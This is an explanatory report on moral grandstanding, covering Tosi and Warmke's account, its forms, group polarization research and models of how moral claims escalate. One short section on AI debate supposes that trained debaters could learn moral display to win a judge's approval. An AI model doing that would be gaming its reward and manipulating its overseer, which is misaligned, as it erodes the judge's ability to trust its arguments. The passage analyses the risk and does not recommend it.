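# Moral grandstanding and the escalation of moral claims

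## What moral grandstanding is

Moral grandstanding is the use of moral talk to make others think well of one's moral qualities. A politician who denounces a rival's corruption largely so that voters will admire her integrity is grandstanding, and so is someone who posts about a famine mainly so that his friends will notice how much he cares. The charge is familiar in politics, but the word comes from baseball. Its earliest known use to mean showing off is in an 1888 book by Michael Kelly, who wrote of players who made impossible catches and then rolled all over the field for the crowd in the grandstand.

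Philosophers took up the subject only recently. Later writers start from the account in Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke's *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), which the two expanded into a book, *Grandstanding: The Use and Abuse of Moral Talk*, in 2020. They think grandstanding is usually wrong. Several critics disagree but mostly accept the definition.

### The desire and the expression

The account has two parts. The first is the recognition desire, which is the speaker's desire for others to regard her, or the group she identifies with, as morally respectable. The second is what Tosi and Warmke call the grandstanding expression, which is what she says or writes in public to satisfy that desire. Grandstanding requires both, so someone who wants to look good but keeps quiet does not grandstand, and neither does someone who condemns an injustice without caring much how this affects her reputation.

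The desire can be modest or ambitious. A speaker may only want to seem decent in a world where she thinks hardly anyone else is, as when she implies that only people like her care enough about immigrants. Or she may want to be seen as a moral paragon, whose concern for immigrants goes far beyond what morality requires. She may want credit for something vague, such as being on the right side, or for something specific, such as her sensitivity to inequality. Some speakers want to impress their own side, some hope that opponents will defer to them, and some would be happy to impress anyone. The speaker need not believe that she has the quality she advertises. Tosi and Warmke give the example of a politician who fakes empathy for factory workers in his speeches, hoping that voters will see him as their most devoted friend.

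Motives are usually mixed. Almost everyone cares at least slightly about looking good, so nearly all moral talk would count as grandstanding if any trace of that desire were enough, and almost none would if it had to be the only motive. Tosi and Warmke require the desire to contribute significantly to what the speaker says, though it need not be her strongest motive. Their test is whether she would be disappointed to find that nobody had come to think well of her in the way she wanted. Suppose a councillor gives a speech about homelessness and later learns that her listeners took up the cause but thought no better of her. If that would disappoint her, the speech was grandstanding, however much she also cared about the homeless.

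Tosi and Warmke (2021), in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*, concede that their test is rough, because it is hard to say how strong a desire must be for someone to be disappointed when it is frustrated. They reply that bragging and lying have equally vague borders, which seems fair. A bigger worry is that the test is too broad. A man who publicly answers a false charge of racism wants people to think him decent and will be disappointed if nobody does, yet few would call his answer grandstanding. Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, suggest a distinction that helps. They argue that wanting others to recognise one's good will is part of belonging to any moral community and is not pathological. The desire behind grandstanding is presumably more self-regarding. This distinction excludes the man's answer, but it also makes grandstanding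 harder to identify, because an observer has to tell which kind of recognition the speaker wants.

On this account, grandstanding does not require insincerity. Tosi and Warmke suspect that most grandstanders believe what they say, and stress that it may also be true, so accusing someone of grandstanding does not rebut their argument. Speakers can even be unaware of the motive, which Tosi and Warmke call unwitting grandstanding. People tend to explain their own behaviour in flattering ways, so a speaker who honestly reports that she spoke up for the victims' sake may be wrong.

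They also intend the two parts to describe only the central cases. They doubt that grandstanding has an illuminating set of necessary and sufficient conditions, any more than love or apology does, and they allow for grandstanding without the recognition desire. A newcomer to public debate might watch grandstanders, conclude that theirs is the ideal way to talk about morality, and copy it in good faith. Other speakers may mainly want to silence a rival, though they often do so by making themselves look more respectable than the rival.

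### The forms it takes

The 2016 article lists five characteristic forms of grandstanding. For each one, Tosi and Warmke use some ordinary facts of social psychology to argue that a person with the recognition desire would find the behaviour attractive.

People pile on when they repeat what others have already said in order to show that they are on the right side. Suppose many people in a discussion have called for a petition against some injustice, and nobody disputes the idea any longer. One more person then announces wholehearted support and reminds everyone of the right side of history, adding only another name to the list of supporters. Piling on can be harsher online, where hundreds of people heap abuse on one offender. *Moralising to Impress*, a magazine piece by Tosi and Warmke from the same year as their book, points to evidence that some of those who join in do not even agree with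 the rule they enforce. They punish the offender so that nobody will doubt their own commitment.

Ramping up means making a stronger moral claim than the previous speakers to look more morally serious. The article illustrates it with an invented exchange about a senator's misconduct. Ann says that the senator acted wrongly and should be publicly censured. Biff finds this feeble and says that people who really cared about justice would try to remove the senator from office. He adds that he will not stand for such behaviour. Cal introduces himself as a long-time fighter for social justice and expresses some sympathy with both proposals. He then asks whether anyone knows the relevant criminal law and suggests criminal charges because, he says, the world is watching. Biff and Cal have raised the proposed response from censure to prosecution without adding any facts about what the senator did,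 only information about themselves.

Praise can escalate in the same way, from calling an act brave to calling it the most selfless act one has ever witnessed. Tosi and Warmke attribute this escalation to people's habit of comparing themselves with one another. They grant that some escalation is innocent, since a speaker who demands more than censure might simply believe that censure is too lenient.

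Trumping up means insisting on a moral problem where there is none, in order to look more perceptive than everyone who missed it. In 2014 President Obama saluted two Marines while holding a coffee cup, and the Republican strategist Karl Rove criticised this as disrespectful. Tosi and Warmke consider Rove's criticism a good example of trumping up, though they say they cannot be certain that he was grandstanding. They compare the logic to Andersen's tale of the princess and the pea, in which only a true princess could be delicate enough to bruise. Unlike piling on or ramping up, trumping up is defined partly by a moral judgment. Anyone who applies the label must already believe that the alleged wrong is not one, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the label fits. Tosi and Warmke accept that a well-meaning person sometimes notices a real problem that most observers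 have missed.

The fourth form of grandstanding in the article is excessive emotional display. A speaker might tell an audience that several times a month she has to pull over on her way to work because the sight of a homeless person upsets her so much. Such displays can impress people because emotion is usually a decent guide to conviction. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that people with stronger emotional reactions to issues such as assisted suicide and the Iraq War also held stronger moral convictions about them. If listeners take outrage as a sign of moral seriousness, a speaker who wants to look serious has a reason to show more outrage than the case deserves.

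The last form of grandstanding is the claim of self-evidence. The speaker declares that the right response is obvious and that she will not go on talking to anyone who cannot see it. This implies that her moral sense is finer than that of people who find the question puzzling. Any doubt, or any suggestion that the question is complicated, then looks like a defect in the person who raises it.

The 2020 book keeps the first four forms and replaces claims of self-evidence with dismissiveness. Someone who claims self-evidence presents the moral question as closed, while someone who is dismissive treats the people on the other side as not worth talking to. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the article's example of self-evidence already contained both. Dismissiveness also covers some behaviour that the earlier label missed, such as refusing to discuss a view on the ground that discussion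 would make it seem normal. Dismissiveness, too, can be innocent. Tosi and Warmke write that if somebody defends slavery in an online thread about the minimum wage, the others may rightly denounce the view and move on.

### Why the words do not settle it

Each of these forms, then, has innocent instances, so wording that fits one of them is at most a symptom of grandstanding. In an essay for The Philosopher, *Moral Grandstanding and the Will to Power*, Tosi and Warmke compare grandstanding with lying. A person who says something false may have made a mistake. To know whether she lied, one has to know whether she thought the statement was false and intended to deceive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt likewise observes in *On Bullshit* that whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind, not on whether the statement is false or has any other property. Two people could post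 an identical sentence about a massacre, one because she wants her government to act and the other because she wants her followers to see that she cares. Only the second is grandstanding, but a reader cannot tell that from the sentence alone.

Grandstanders also have a reason to make their grandstanding hard to spot. A person who announces that she is morally excellent will seem vain, so she implies it through a remark about the world. The 2020 book says it is hard to invent a sentence that is both obviously grandstanding and something a person might really say. In real conversations, according to the book, it often seems obvious that someone is grandstanding, given the speaker's character, past moral talk and tone of voice, and what others have said.

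Flowerree and Satta doubt that people can reliably tell who is grandstanding. Observers think too well of their own side and too badly of the other, and on social media they often know little about the conversations and assumptions behind a stranger's remark. Flowerree and Satta argue that even people who know the context usually lack the evidence to judge. They do not deny that grandstanding is common. A researcher with good data might establish that many people do it, even if ordinary observers could not reliably identify them.

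Evan Westra, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises a related objection to the list of forms. If the motive is so well hidden, how does anyone know that the people in a pile-on want status, when they might just be angry? The objection is strong. Tosi and Warmke have good reasons to predict that people who seek moral recognition will pile on, ramp up and so forth, but the psychology behind the list cannot show that most people who do these things are seeking recognition. Showing that requires a separate measure of the motive, which a later questionnaire tries to provide.

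### Neighbouring concepts

The nearest everyday term is virtue signalling, which is usually hostile. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to grandstanding. Tosi, in the Public Affairs Council's interview *Why We 'Grandstand' and Why It Matters* (2020), treats grandstanding as a subset of virtue signalling. He says people signal virtue, consciously or not, whenever they say or do something from which others could infer their values, and he doesn't object to that. They grandstand when they do it to impress others. Westra, in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, treats the two terms as synonyms, and reports that Tosi and Warmke avoid the popular one because they find it politically charged and easy to misunderstand. Since both usages are current, this report uses a neutral term, moral display, for any wording that presents the speaker as morally good or serious, whatever the motive.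 An observer can identify moral display from a transcript, but not grandstanding, because grandstanding depends on the speaker's motive.

Hypocrisy is a mismatch between the standards a person proclaims and the way she behaves. Grandstanding and hypocrisy often go together, as when a man lectures the public about marital fidelity to improve his reputation while having an affair. But a vegan who boasts about her diet to impress her friends, and keeps to it strictly, is grandstanding without hypocrisy. A father who secretly smokes and tells his son not to start may be a hypocrite without thinking about his reputation.

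For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is indifference to whether what one says is true. He comes close to describing a grandstander when he imagines a Fourth of July orator speaking bombastically about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings. He is not lying about American history, and he hardly cares what they believe about it. But Frankfurt offers this speech as an example of humbug, a notion he takes from the philosopher Max Black, and a grandstander need not be indifferent to the truth. She may check every figure in her speech on child poverty and still give it for the applause. Tosi and Warmke accordingly say that grandstanding need not be bullshitting, though they think it can do similar damage to public debate.

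Sincere moral conviction is the related phenomenon hardest to distinguish from grandstanding, because it can produce the same talk. Skitka describes moral convictions as beliefs that the holder takes to apply to everyone, thinks fairly obvious, and feels strongly about. A person who holds one will naturally express outrage and say that the answer is plain, which are two of the five forms of grandstanding in the 2016 article. Russell Blackford, who reviewed the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, similarly observes that religious or ideological zealots may act as grandstanders do, out of zeal and without vanity. Conviction and grandstanding can also occur together, as when a campaigner is certain of her cause and keen for others to admire her certainty.

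Following work in social psychology, Tosi and Warmke distinguish two ways moral talk can bring status. A speaker gains prestige when others admire her, for instance as an unusually caring or perceptive person. She gains dominance when others defer to her because they fear she will shame or silence them.

### AI debate

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The hope is that people could use it to supervise systems that know more than they do, because a judge who would never find the mistake in a long argument may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Developers can also train debaters by using the judge's approval as the reward, so that the debaters come to do more of whatever wins. When the question is one of fact, the judge can often check something, such as a quoted line in a document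 or a single step in a calculation. If the debaters argue over whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to the younger of two patients, they can expose each other's factual errors and inconsistencies, but no document contains the answer. A judge who is still unsure may then lean towards the side that seems to take morality more seriously. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that condemning bad behaviour makes a speaker look morally good, and does so more convincingly than saying directly that she behaves well. Those studies concerned opinions of a person rather than verdicts on an argument, so it remains a conjecture that moral display would sway a judge in a debate. If it did, a debater could learn moral display through training without having any recognition desire.

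## How competition for standing pushes moral claims upward

People can ramp up without planning to escalate. Tosi and Warmke expect a "moral arms race" wherever speakers want to look more respectable than others, because people judge themselves against those around them, a habit psychologists call social comparison. In the exchange about the senator, Biff probably thought he was more serious about justice than most people before he heard anyone else's view. If he also had censure in mind, Ann's proposal shows him that his position is only average, and he has to ask for more to keep his place. Ann then looks mild, and she may revise her position in turn.

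Tosi and Warmke take their explanation of how moral claims escalate from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) explains that people want a certain place relative to others, but cannot know which opinion would give it to them until the others have spoken. Someone seeking moral standing wants to be a little beyond the average on the admirable side, whereas a conformist moves to the average. Sunstein quotes the psychologist Roger Brown, for whom being virtuous means differing from the mean "in the right direction and to the right degree". If everyone wants to differ from the mean in this way, the mean has to move.

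### Experiments on group polarization

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move people further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists discovered it while studying risk. In 1961 James Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve dilemmas. In one, someone with a secure job for life could join a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to state the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. Each student answered alone, then had to agree on an answer with his group, and finally answered privately again. By Sunstein's account, twelve of the thirteen groups took more risk than their members had favoured beforehand. The private answers shifted less uniformly, with 39% becoming riskier, 16% becoming more cautious and 45% not changing.

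The direction in which discussion moved a group depended on where its members had started, and groups that started near an extreme moved furthest. Early experiments seemed to show that groups had a taste for risk, but later ones found questions on which groups grew more cautious, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Political attitudes shift similarly. Brauer et al. (1995) recount a study by Moscovici and Zavalloni in which French students who liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after discussing them.

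The experiment closest to moral talk concerned punishment. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an earlier study in which about 3,000 people eligible for jury service first rated, alone, how severely a defendant deserved punishment on a scale from 0 to 8, then met in groups of six to agree on a verdict. On this scale, discussion exaggerated leniency as well as outrage. The group's verdict was typically higher than its median member's initial rating when that rating was 4 or more, and typically lower when it was less than 4. Groups were harsher than their members had been alone about a badly built yacht on which a man nearly drowned, but more lenient about an escalator that stopped suddenly and made a shopper fall.

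Awards in dollars mostly went up. Discussion raised low awards as well as high ones, and in 27% of cases the group's award equalled or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. One jury whose members had started between $200,000 and $10 million agreed on $50 million. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. A substantial majority of the University of Chicago law students in a follow-up agreed that the higher side was easier to argue. I would expect

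 the same asymmetry in much moral condemnation, because a speaker who argues for a smaller penalty can seem to be excusing the wrong. Claims could then climb even among people with no interest in their own standing.

### The rival explanation

The participants may simply have heard new arguments, so none of these results proves that they were competing for status. Suppose six people lean towards punishing the senator, and each knows two reasons for it and one against. If the reasons for punishment are all different but everyone has the same reason against, each person knows two reasons for and one against before the discussion, and twelve for and one against after it. All six could reasonably become more severe.

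People who learn what others think, without hearing any reasons, shift about half as far as they do after a discussion, which supports the social comparison explanation. Sunstein points out that this evidence is inconclusive, because someone who learns that five others favour a risky choice may take their opinion as a sign that the choice is sound. He also describes an experiment that is hard to explain by a wish to impress others. Students polarized most when they communicated by computer from separate rooms and the experimenters stressed that they belonged to a group. People who cannot be seen have less reputation to protect, though they may still want to think well of themselves.

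A more direct test put people with opposite views in the same group. The two sides should move apart if members compare themselves with their own side, but closer together if they respond to arguments, since each side hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the two sides moved much closer together. Ordinary polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The sides converged least on popular topics, presumably because people already knew the arguments.

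*Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* concluded that arguments alone could explain polarization. Sanders and Baron replied that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. The depolarization result is hard to reconcile with comparison as the main cause, but the exposure result suggests that comparison plays some part. Brauer et al. add a third process, in which people who keep repeating their own view come to hold it more strongly.

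A group's average can also rise without anyone going beyond the majority's original view. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, propose that many reported shifts come from a minority adopting the majority's position. If five people rate an offence 7 and one rates it 3, the average is 6.33. If the dissenter gives in, the average rises to 7. This cannot explain the $50 million award, which was five times what any juror had first proposed.

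### When claims climb and when they do not

How fast competing speakers escalate depends on whom they compare themselves with. Suppose they rate the severity of a wrong from 0 to 10, and the first speaker says 3. Each later speaker could aim 1 point above the average of all the claims so far, or 1 point above the last speaker's claim.

| Speaker | 1 above the average so far | 1 above the last speaker |
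|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.83 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.08 | 7 |
| 8 | 5.59 | 10 |

Under the first rule, the steps shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, because the early, milder claims hold the average down. The claims keep rising, but they don't reach 10 until the 617th speaker, compared with the eighth under the second rule. A conversation in which people notice only the latest or loudest contribution should therefore escalate much faster than one in which they remember everything.

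Both rules assume that speakers care about their position relative to others. A simple desire for credit does not produce a climb. Let t be the severity a speaker sincerely believes in and x the severity she claims. She gains b for each point of severity, and straying from her real view costs her (c/2)(x − t)², which covers her discomfort and the risk of sounding absurd. Her payoff is

bx − (c/2)(x − t)².

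One more point of severity gains her b and loses her c(x − t). She does best where the gain and loss are equal, at x = t + b/c. If t is 3, b is 2 and c is 1, she claims a severity of 5. The formula doesn't include anyone else's claim, so if everyone is like her, the tenth speaker exaggerates to 5 just as the first did, and claims don't escalate.

A speaker's claim rises with the others' claims only if their claims change what she gains by going further. Enjoying being above the average is not enough. If she gains b for every point by which she exceeds the average, a higher average makes her worse off, but another point of severity still brings her b, so she still says 5. A reward for making the strongest claim can make her go further. Suppose that a speaker wins admiration worth 9 if she beats the strongest claim so far by at least 1 point, and nothing otherwise. Everyone sincerely believes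 3, and c is 1. The second speaker says 4 and loses 0.5 by doing so, and the next three say 5, 6 and 7. Saying 7 loses the fifth speaker 8, slightly less than the 9 she gains. The sixth speaker would lose 12.5 by saying 8, so he says 3.

In general, with a prize of B, nobody will claim more than t + √(2B/c). This ceiling rises if the prize grows or if someone with a more severe sincere view joins. When a judge picks one winner from two AI debaters, the reward also depends on being ahead, though not necessarily on making the more severe claim. If only the final leader wins the prize, a shrewd first speaker may claim 7 at once, so that nobody can profit by going further. The audience would then hear an extreme opening claim but no escalation.

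### How reputation distorts what people say

People also shade their claims to avoid looking bad. The economist Stephen Morris modelled this in *Political Correctness* (2001). His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks mistaken, only so that he will listen to her later.

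In the model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. An adviser receives a signal that is usually right and reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker. A good adviser shares the decision maker's goals, while a bad one always wants him to act as if the truth were 1. The decision maker acts on the report, learns the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser, and then consults her on a second question.

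Suppose he initially thinks it equally likely that she is good or bad, and the signal is right three times in four. A good adviser reports her signal honestly, while a bad one always says 1. Bayes' rule then gives the decision maker's new probability that she is good:

- If she says 0, it rises to 100%, because only a good adviser would say that.
- If she says 1 and is right, it falls to 43%.
- If she says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 20%.

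So an honest adviser who says 1 loses reputation even when she turns out to be right. If the second question matters enough to her, she will start saying 0 against her own evidence. Morris proves that when reputation matters enough, the reports carry no information about either the truth or the adviser's character. As good advisers say 0 more often, a bad adviser who says 1 becomes easier to identify, and the decision maker would hardly believe her anyway. She therefore stops saying 1 too, and her reports become the same as a good adviser's.

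This distorts the adviser's message but cannot make it escalate, since she has only two possible messages. Morris comes closer to escalation when he imagines that she makes the decision herself. A good adviser who cares enough about her reputation can then choose something so far from what a bad adviser wants that the bad one would not imitate her. The result also depends on everyone knowing which way a bad adviser leans. If the audience worried equally about bias in both directions, a good adviser in the two-message model could safely tell the truth. Morris's argument therefore applies best where people fear one particular accusation, such as being soft on corruption.

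The economist Timur Kuran studies people who hide their views from everyone around them. He calls this preference falsification and defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) summarises the theory with a scale from 0 to 100. A person may really want 30 and also value saying so, while society would treat her best if she said 70. If she weighs all of this, she will probably say something in between.

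Kuran adds that people have thresholds for changing their public position. Someone who privately favours 20 might publicly support 0 when average public opinion is 59, but switch to 100 when it reaches 60. Her switch raises the average, which may push others past their own thresholds, so a few switches can set off a sudden swing. On this theory people mostly follow the crowd rather than try to outdo it. But when moderates hide their views, they can intensify the competition Sunstein describes. If those who would say 3 keep quiet or say 5, the average rises, and anyone who wants to be above it has to take a higher position.

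Rasmusen objects that people who want to express their individuality may not state their real view. Someone who favours 30 like everyone else might shout 100 to stand out. He also notes that people exaggerate to influence a decision. If a committee of five averages its members' proposed penalties and four members propose 3, the fifth has to propose 8 to get a result of 4. An observer might accuse her of grandstanding even if she doesn't care what the others think of her.

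### Extreme views and certainty

Strong claims may also spread because the people who make them sound more confident. In *Extremists are more confident*, Heinzelmann and Tran ran or reanalysed five studies, mostly on the ethics of genetic technology. Participants typically rated a moral claim on a six-point scale and then said how confident they were in their rating. The correlation between extremity and confidence was 0.63 in the pilot, with 79 online workers, about 0.6 among 33 teenagers at weekend workshops, and 0.75 among 16 members of the public at a consumer conference. A reanalysed brain-imaging study had not measured confidence, but participants gave extreme judgments faster, which usually indicates confidence. In the last study, with 48 students, confidence rose by about 14 percentage points with each step away from the middle of the scale.

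Confidence is a form of higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a belief is, and listeners use it. In one experiment that Heinzelmann and Tran cite, people preferred the more confident financial advisers and believed those advisers were right. Because people with extreme views also tend to be more confident, a listener who hears a moderate and an extremist will tend to think the extremist has better evidence. Extreme views could then gain ground even among people who want only the truth and have no recognition desire.

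The five studies show that people with more extreme views tend to be more confident, but they did not test whether that confidence leads listeners to adopt extreme views. In the student study, pairs discussed the claims in an anonymous chat. Their confidence in the claims they discussed rose from about 76% to 82% and their opinions converged, but opinions can converge without becoming more extreme. A rating near the middle may also mean that someone has no opinion, in which case low confidence would be unsurprising. People at both ends of the scale were confident, so certainty would make a group more severe only if most of its confident members already held severe views. Someone certain that gene editing is harmless would sway listeners as strongly as someone certain that it is monstrous.

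### What stops a climb

In the prize example, speakers stop escalating when the drawbacks of a stronger claim outweigh the admiration it would earn. One drawback is that an implausible claim makes the speaker look foolish. A speaker may look principled for wanting the senator prosecuted, but will look foolish for wanting her imprisoned for life over a padded expense claim. A well-informed audience will recognize an implausible claim sooner. The drawbacks also grow when speakers have to act on what they say, for instance by paying towards the campaign they demand.

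Audiences can discount exaggerated claims, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the exaggeration. Suppose listeners know that everyone exaggerates by 2 points and subtract 2 from every claim. They now understand each speaker correctly, but a speaker who honestly says 3 will seem to believe 1. Everyone therefore has to keep exaggerating to be understood, and a newcomer who doesn't know the custom will misread the conversation. Morris regards such a change of code as mostly harmless because listeners can still work out what people mean. To reduce the exaggeration itself, the audience has to give less credit for each extra point of severity, and halving the credit halves the exaggeration.

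Experiments with mixed groups suggest that opponents also help, at least if they are willing to listen. But when Sunstein reviewed the research in 1999, he found no study of groups that met repeatedly and no adequate explanation of why groups stop polarizing. He guessed that something from outside usually intervenes, such as new members with new arguments or a leader who sees an advantage in moderation. When moderates leave in disgust, the group becomes more polarized because it loses their milder claims.

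## The case that grandstanding damages moral debate

Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding harms moral debate, partly by driving people away in disgust. Their case starts from the view, defended in their 2016 article, that the main purpose of public moral talk is to improve people's moral beliefs or the world. A speaker identifies something as wrong, and may explain why or recommend a response. She can have other aims too. A journalist who exposes a cruel landlord partly to win a prize does nothing objectionable, as long as the prize doesn't tempt her to distort the story. Tosi and Warmke object to grandstanding because they think the wish to impress makes moral talk less effective at achieving its main purpose.

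Moral talk may have a further purpose, however. In the interview *Moral Grandstanding with Brandon Warmke* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2021), Warmke himself says people use it to find out whom to trust. If so, a speaker who lets others see her moral commitments gives them information they need. That doesn't excuse exaggeration, since the information is useful only if it is accurate. But wanting recognition is then less foreign to moral talk than wanting a prize is to journalism.

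Tosi and Warmke try not to rely on any one moral theory, so they offer arguments about consequences, respect and character. They also distinguish a single act of grandstanding from the general practice, because an act that does no measurable harm may belong to a practice that does a lot of harm. In 2016 their claims about consequences were predictions drawn from research on other subjects. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, a later psychological study, describes grandstanding as previously "unexamined by behavioral science". Westra, reviewing the 2020 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, still considered many of its claims about consequences "highly conjectural".

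### Cynicism

According to the argument from cynicism, listeners who notice that many speakers want to look good will start to suspect the same of others, and some will conclude that moral talk is only ever about reputation. They then stop listening or stop taking part. Warmke compares this to the boy who cried wolf. A single act of grandstanding adds very little cynicism, so the argument mainly targets the practice. But Tosi and Warmke think that small amounts can multiply, because the psychologists Kruger and Gilovich found that people already expect others to be more self-serving than they really are. A few grandstanders could therefore make listeners suspicious of speakers who have no such motive.

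The philosopher Sam Berstler, in *Conversation's Seedy Underbelly*, thinks this argument should concern everyone, and restates it as one about silencing. Suppose a nurse sincerely reports that her hospital is neglecting its patients. If her listeners assume that everyone who talks this way wants applause, she can't show them she is serious, whatever words she chooses.

The harm depends on listeners ignoring a claim because of the speaker's motive, which is a mistake because a grandstander's claim may still be true. The 2016 article doesn't establish that listeners commonly make this mistake, or that grandstanding leads them to it. It cites studies linking cynicism to worse workplaces and even heart disease, but none showing that grandstanding causes cynicism.

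Talk about grandstanding might also make people cynical about moral claims. Westra worries that Tosi and Warmke's book encourages a cynical view in which almost any moral claim can look like status seeking, though he notes that they considered this risk and thought it minimal. In 2016 they conceded that they might be unduly cynical themselves. They blamed their cynicism partly on how common grandstanding is and so took it as support for their argument, but it would support Westra's worry equally well.

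### Outrage exhaustion

Tosi and Warmke value outrage because listeners can usually take it as a sign that something is seriously wrong. But grandstanders express it over minor matters. Warmke says that someone who is as angry about Halloween costumes as about historic injustices has "one setting and that's 11". Tosi and Warmke predict that, as a result, listeners will find it harder to tell when outrage is a response to a real injustice, and people will find it harder to feel outrage when they should. They call both effects outrage exhaustion.

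Outrage is less informative when a speaker expresses it about minor incidents as well as serious ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 incidents are serious. If only those 10 outrage her, every incident that outrages her is serious. If 30 of the 90 minor ones also outrage her, only one in four is. If all 100 do, listeners learn nothing from her outrage, since they already knew that one incident in ten is serious. Listeners can correct for a speaker who exaggerates everything by the same amount, but not for one who reacts to every incident as strongly as possible.

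Berstler doubts that the damage to the signal would last. She thinks Tosi and Warmke treat the means of expressing outrage as a fixed stock, whereas people invent new words when old ones wear out, as they do with euphemisms. If "fascist" comes to mean little more than "someone whose politics I dislike", people will use another word for what it used to mean. She is probably right about vocabulary, although grandstanders can overuse the new word too. Her argument gives less reason to think that people's capacity to feel outrage would recover.

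According to Scientific American's *Outrage Fatigue Is Real. These Tips May Help*, researchers have not studied outrage fatigue well, but some related experiments bear on the predictions. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 1,819 Americans learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment from severe examples, marginal ones or a mixture. Stretching a concept to cover marginal cases made the harm seem less serious. This fits the worry about trumping up, because a person who calls every rude email bullying may make bullying seem less serious to everyone else.

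The evidence on feelings is more mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical* describes a study that texted 607 people headlines about fictional corporate misconduct over 15 days. Reading about a wrong several times made it seem less wrong. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, also found that repetition reduced condemnation. But when they highlighted over a million negative reactions to each wrong, repetition still dulled people's feelings but no longer reduced condemnation, apparently because the crowd's outrage continued to influence their judgment. None of these experiments compared warranted outrage with outrage put on for show, so they are evidence about overexposure and only indirectly about grandstanding.

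### Polarization and truth

Competition for standing can lead people to make stronger moral claims, and the stronger claim is sometimes the better one. Warmke accepts that extreme views aren't false just because they are extreme, but he objects that people competing for standing adopt them for the wrong reason. Suppose one person supports a minimum wage of $15, and another says that anyone who really cared about the poor would support $20. If the second speaker chose $20 only to seem more caring, it would only be luck if that were the best policy.

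In a 2017 essay, Tosi and Warmke add that the winner of such a contest will see little reason to compromise with people he considers morally impure. Outsiders who hear only extreme claims may also decide that morality is a nasty business. They make this argument against both single acts of grandstanding, which can escalate the claims in one conversation, and the general practice, which can drive whole populations apart.

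Berstler examines what the argument assumes about speakers. She imagines a philosophy department setting travel funds for its graduate students. One professor proposes $500, the next $650 and a third $800, until everyone supports a figure that they all think is too high. The bidding gets this far only if the professors want esteem much more than they want to say what they think. They must also believe that their colleagues will see a higher figure as a sign of greater moral concern, an assumption Berstler finds plausible.

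Berstler also suggests how an honest professor might join in. If he is sure that he is morally better than the previous speaker, he may persuade himself that $800 really is the right amount. His wish to be honest then no longer holds him back. This would explain how grandstanders can escalate and still believe what they say, as Tosi and Warmke think most do. But Berstler doesn't test this hypothesis about self-deception.

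Warmke cites survey evidence that the people who grandstand most are also the most politically polarized. But people with extreme views may simply be keener to display them, so the correlation doesn't show that grandstanding drives people apart. Whether the competition leads away from the truth also depends on what audiences admire. If they admired careful estimates of how a higher minimum wage affects employment, speakers seeking admiration would have a reason to provide them. Warmke considers a norm under which people gain status by being "nuanced and careful and boring", but finds it hard to imagine.

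### Free riding

Tosi and Warmke also object to single acts of grandstanding that do no detectable damage. They argue that moral talk works because enough people follow the rules that keep it useful and pass up chances to promote themselves. A grandstander benefits from their restraint while collecting admiration for herself. She disrespects others by treating herself as exempt from rules that bind everyone else. Warmke compares moral talk to a shared pasture that people have to protect from their own selfish uses. Christianity Today's *Grandstanding is Disrespectful of Others* compares grandstanding to voting more than once, which works only because almost everybody else votes once.

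This argument depends on the assumption that grandstanding generally earns admiration, for which Tosi and Warmke offer no evidence. It is also in tension with the argument from cynicism. A free rider needs most other speakers to hold back so that moral talk stays credible enough to exploit, but cynicism spreads when so many people grandstand that listeners stop believing anyone. Both could happen in turn, with early grandstanders benefiting from other people's restraint until so many others join them that moral talk loses its credibility.

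In their 2017 essay, Tosi and Warmke say that everyone has used moral talk to look impressive. If everyone does this now and then, it is less clear that any one person who does it is taking advantage of the rest. The complaint is more convincing against someone who does it far more than others.

### Claims to superior insight

Some grandstanders present themselves as better judges of morality than other people. Tosi and Warmke call this a kind of "power grab". They think people discussing a moral question should normally treat one another as peers and settle the question by the quality of the reasoning.

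Tosi and Warmke consider a hard case for their view. The United States freed five Taliban detainees in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. Some members of the military community defended prisoner exchanges by saying that their experience let them understand the practice better than civilians could. Tosi and Warmke are willing to grant that this was true, and that civilians would have had more accurate beliefs if they had deferred to them. They still think that people with greater insight should offer reasons everyone can follow before declaring that others could never understand.

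This argument depends less on facts about society than the others do, but it applies only to some grandstanders. It doesn't apply to a man who merely wants to seem decent, because he claims no authority over anyone. A woman who dismisses her opponents as too backward to deserve an answer disrespects them even if she doesn't want to be admired, so listeners can object to how she treats people without guessing her motive.

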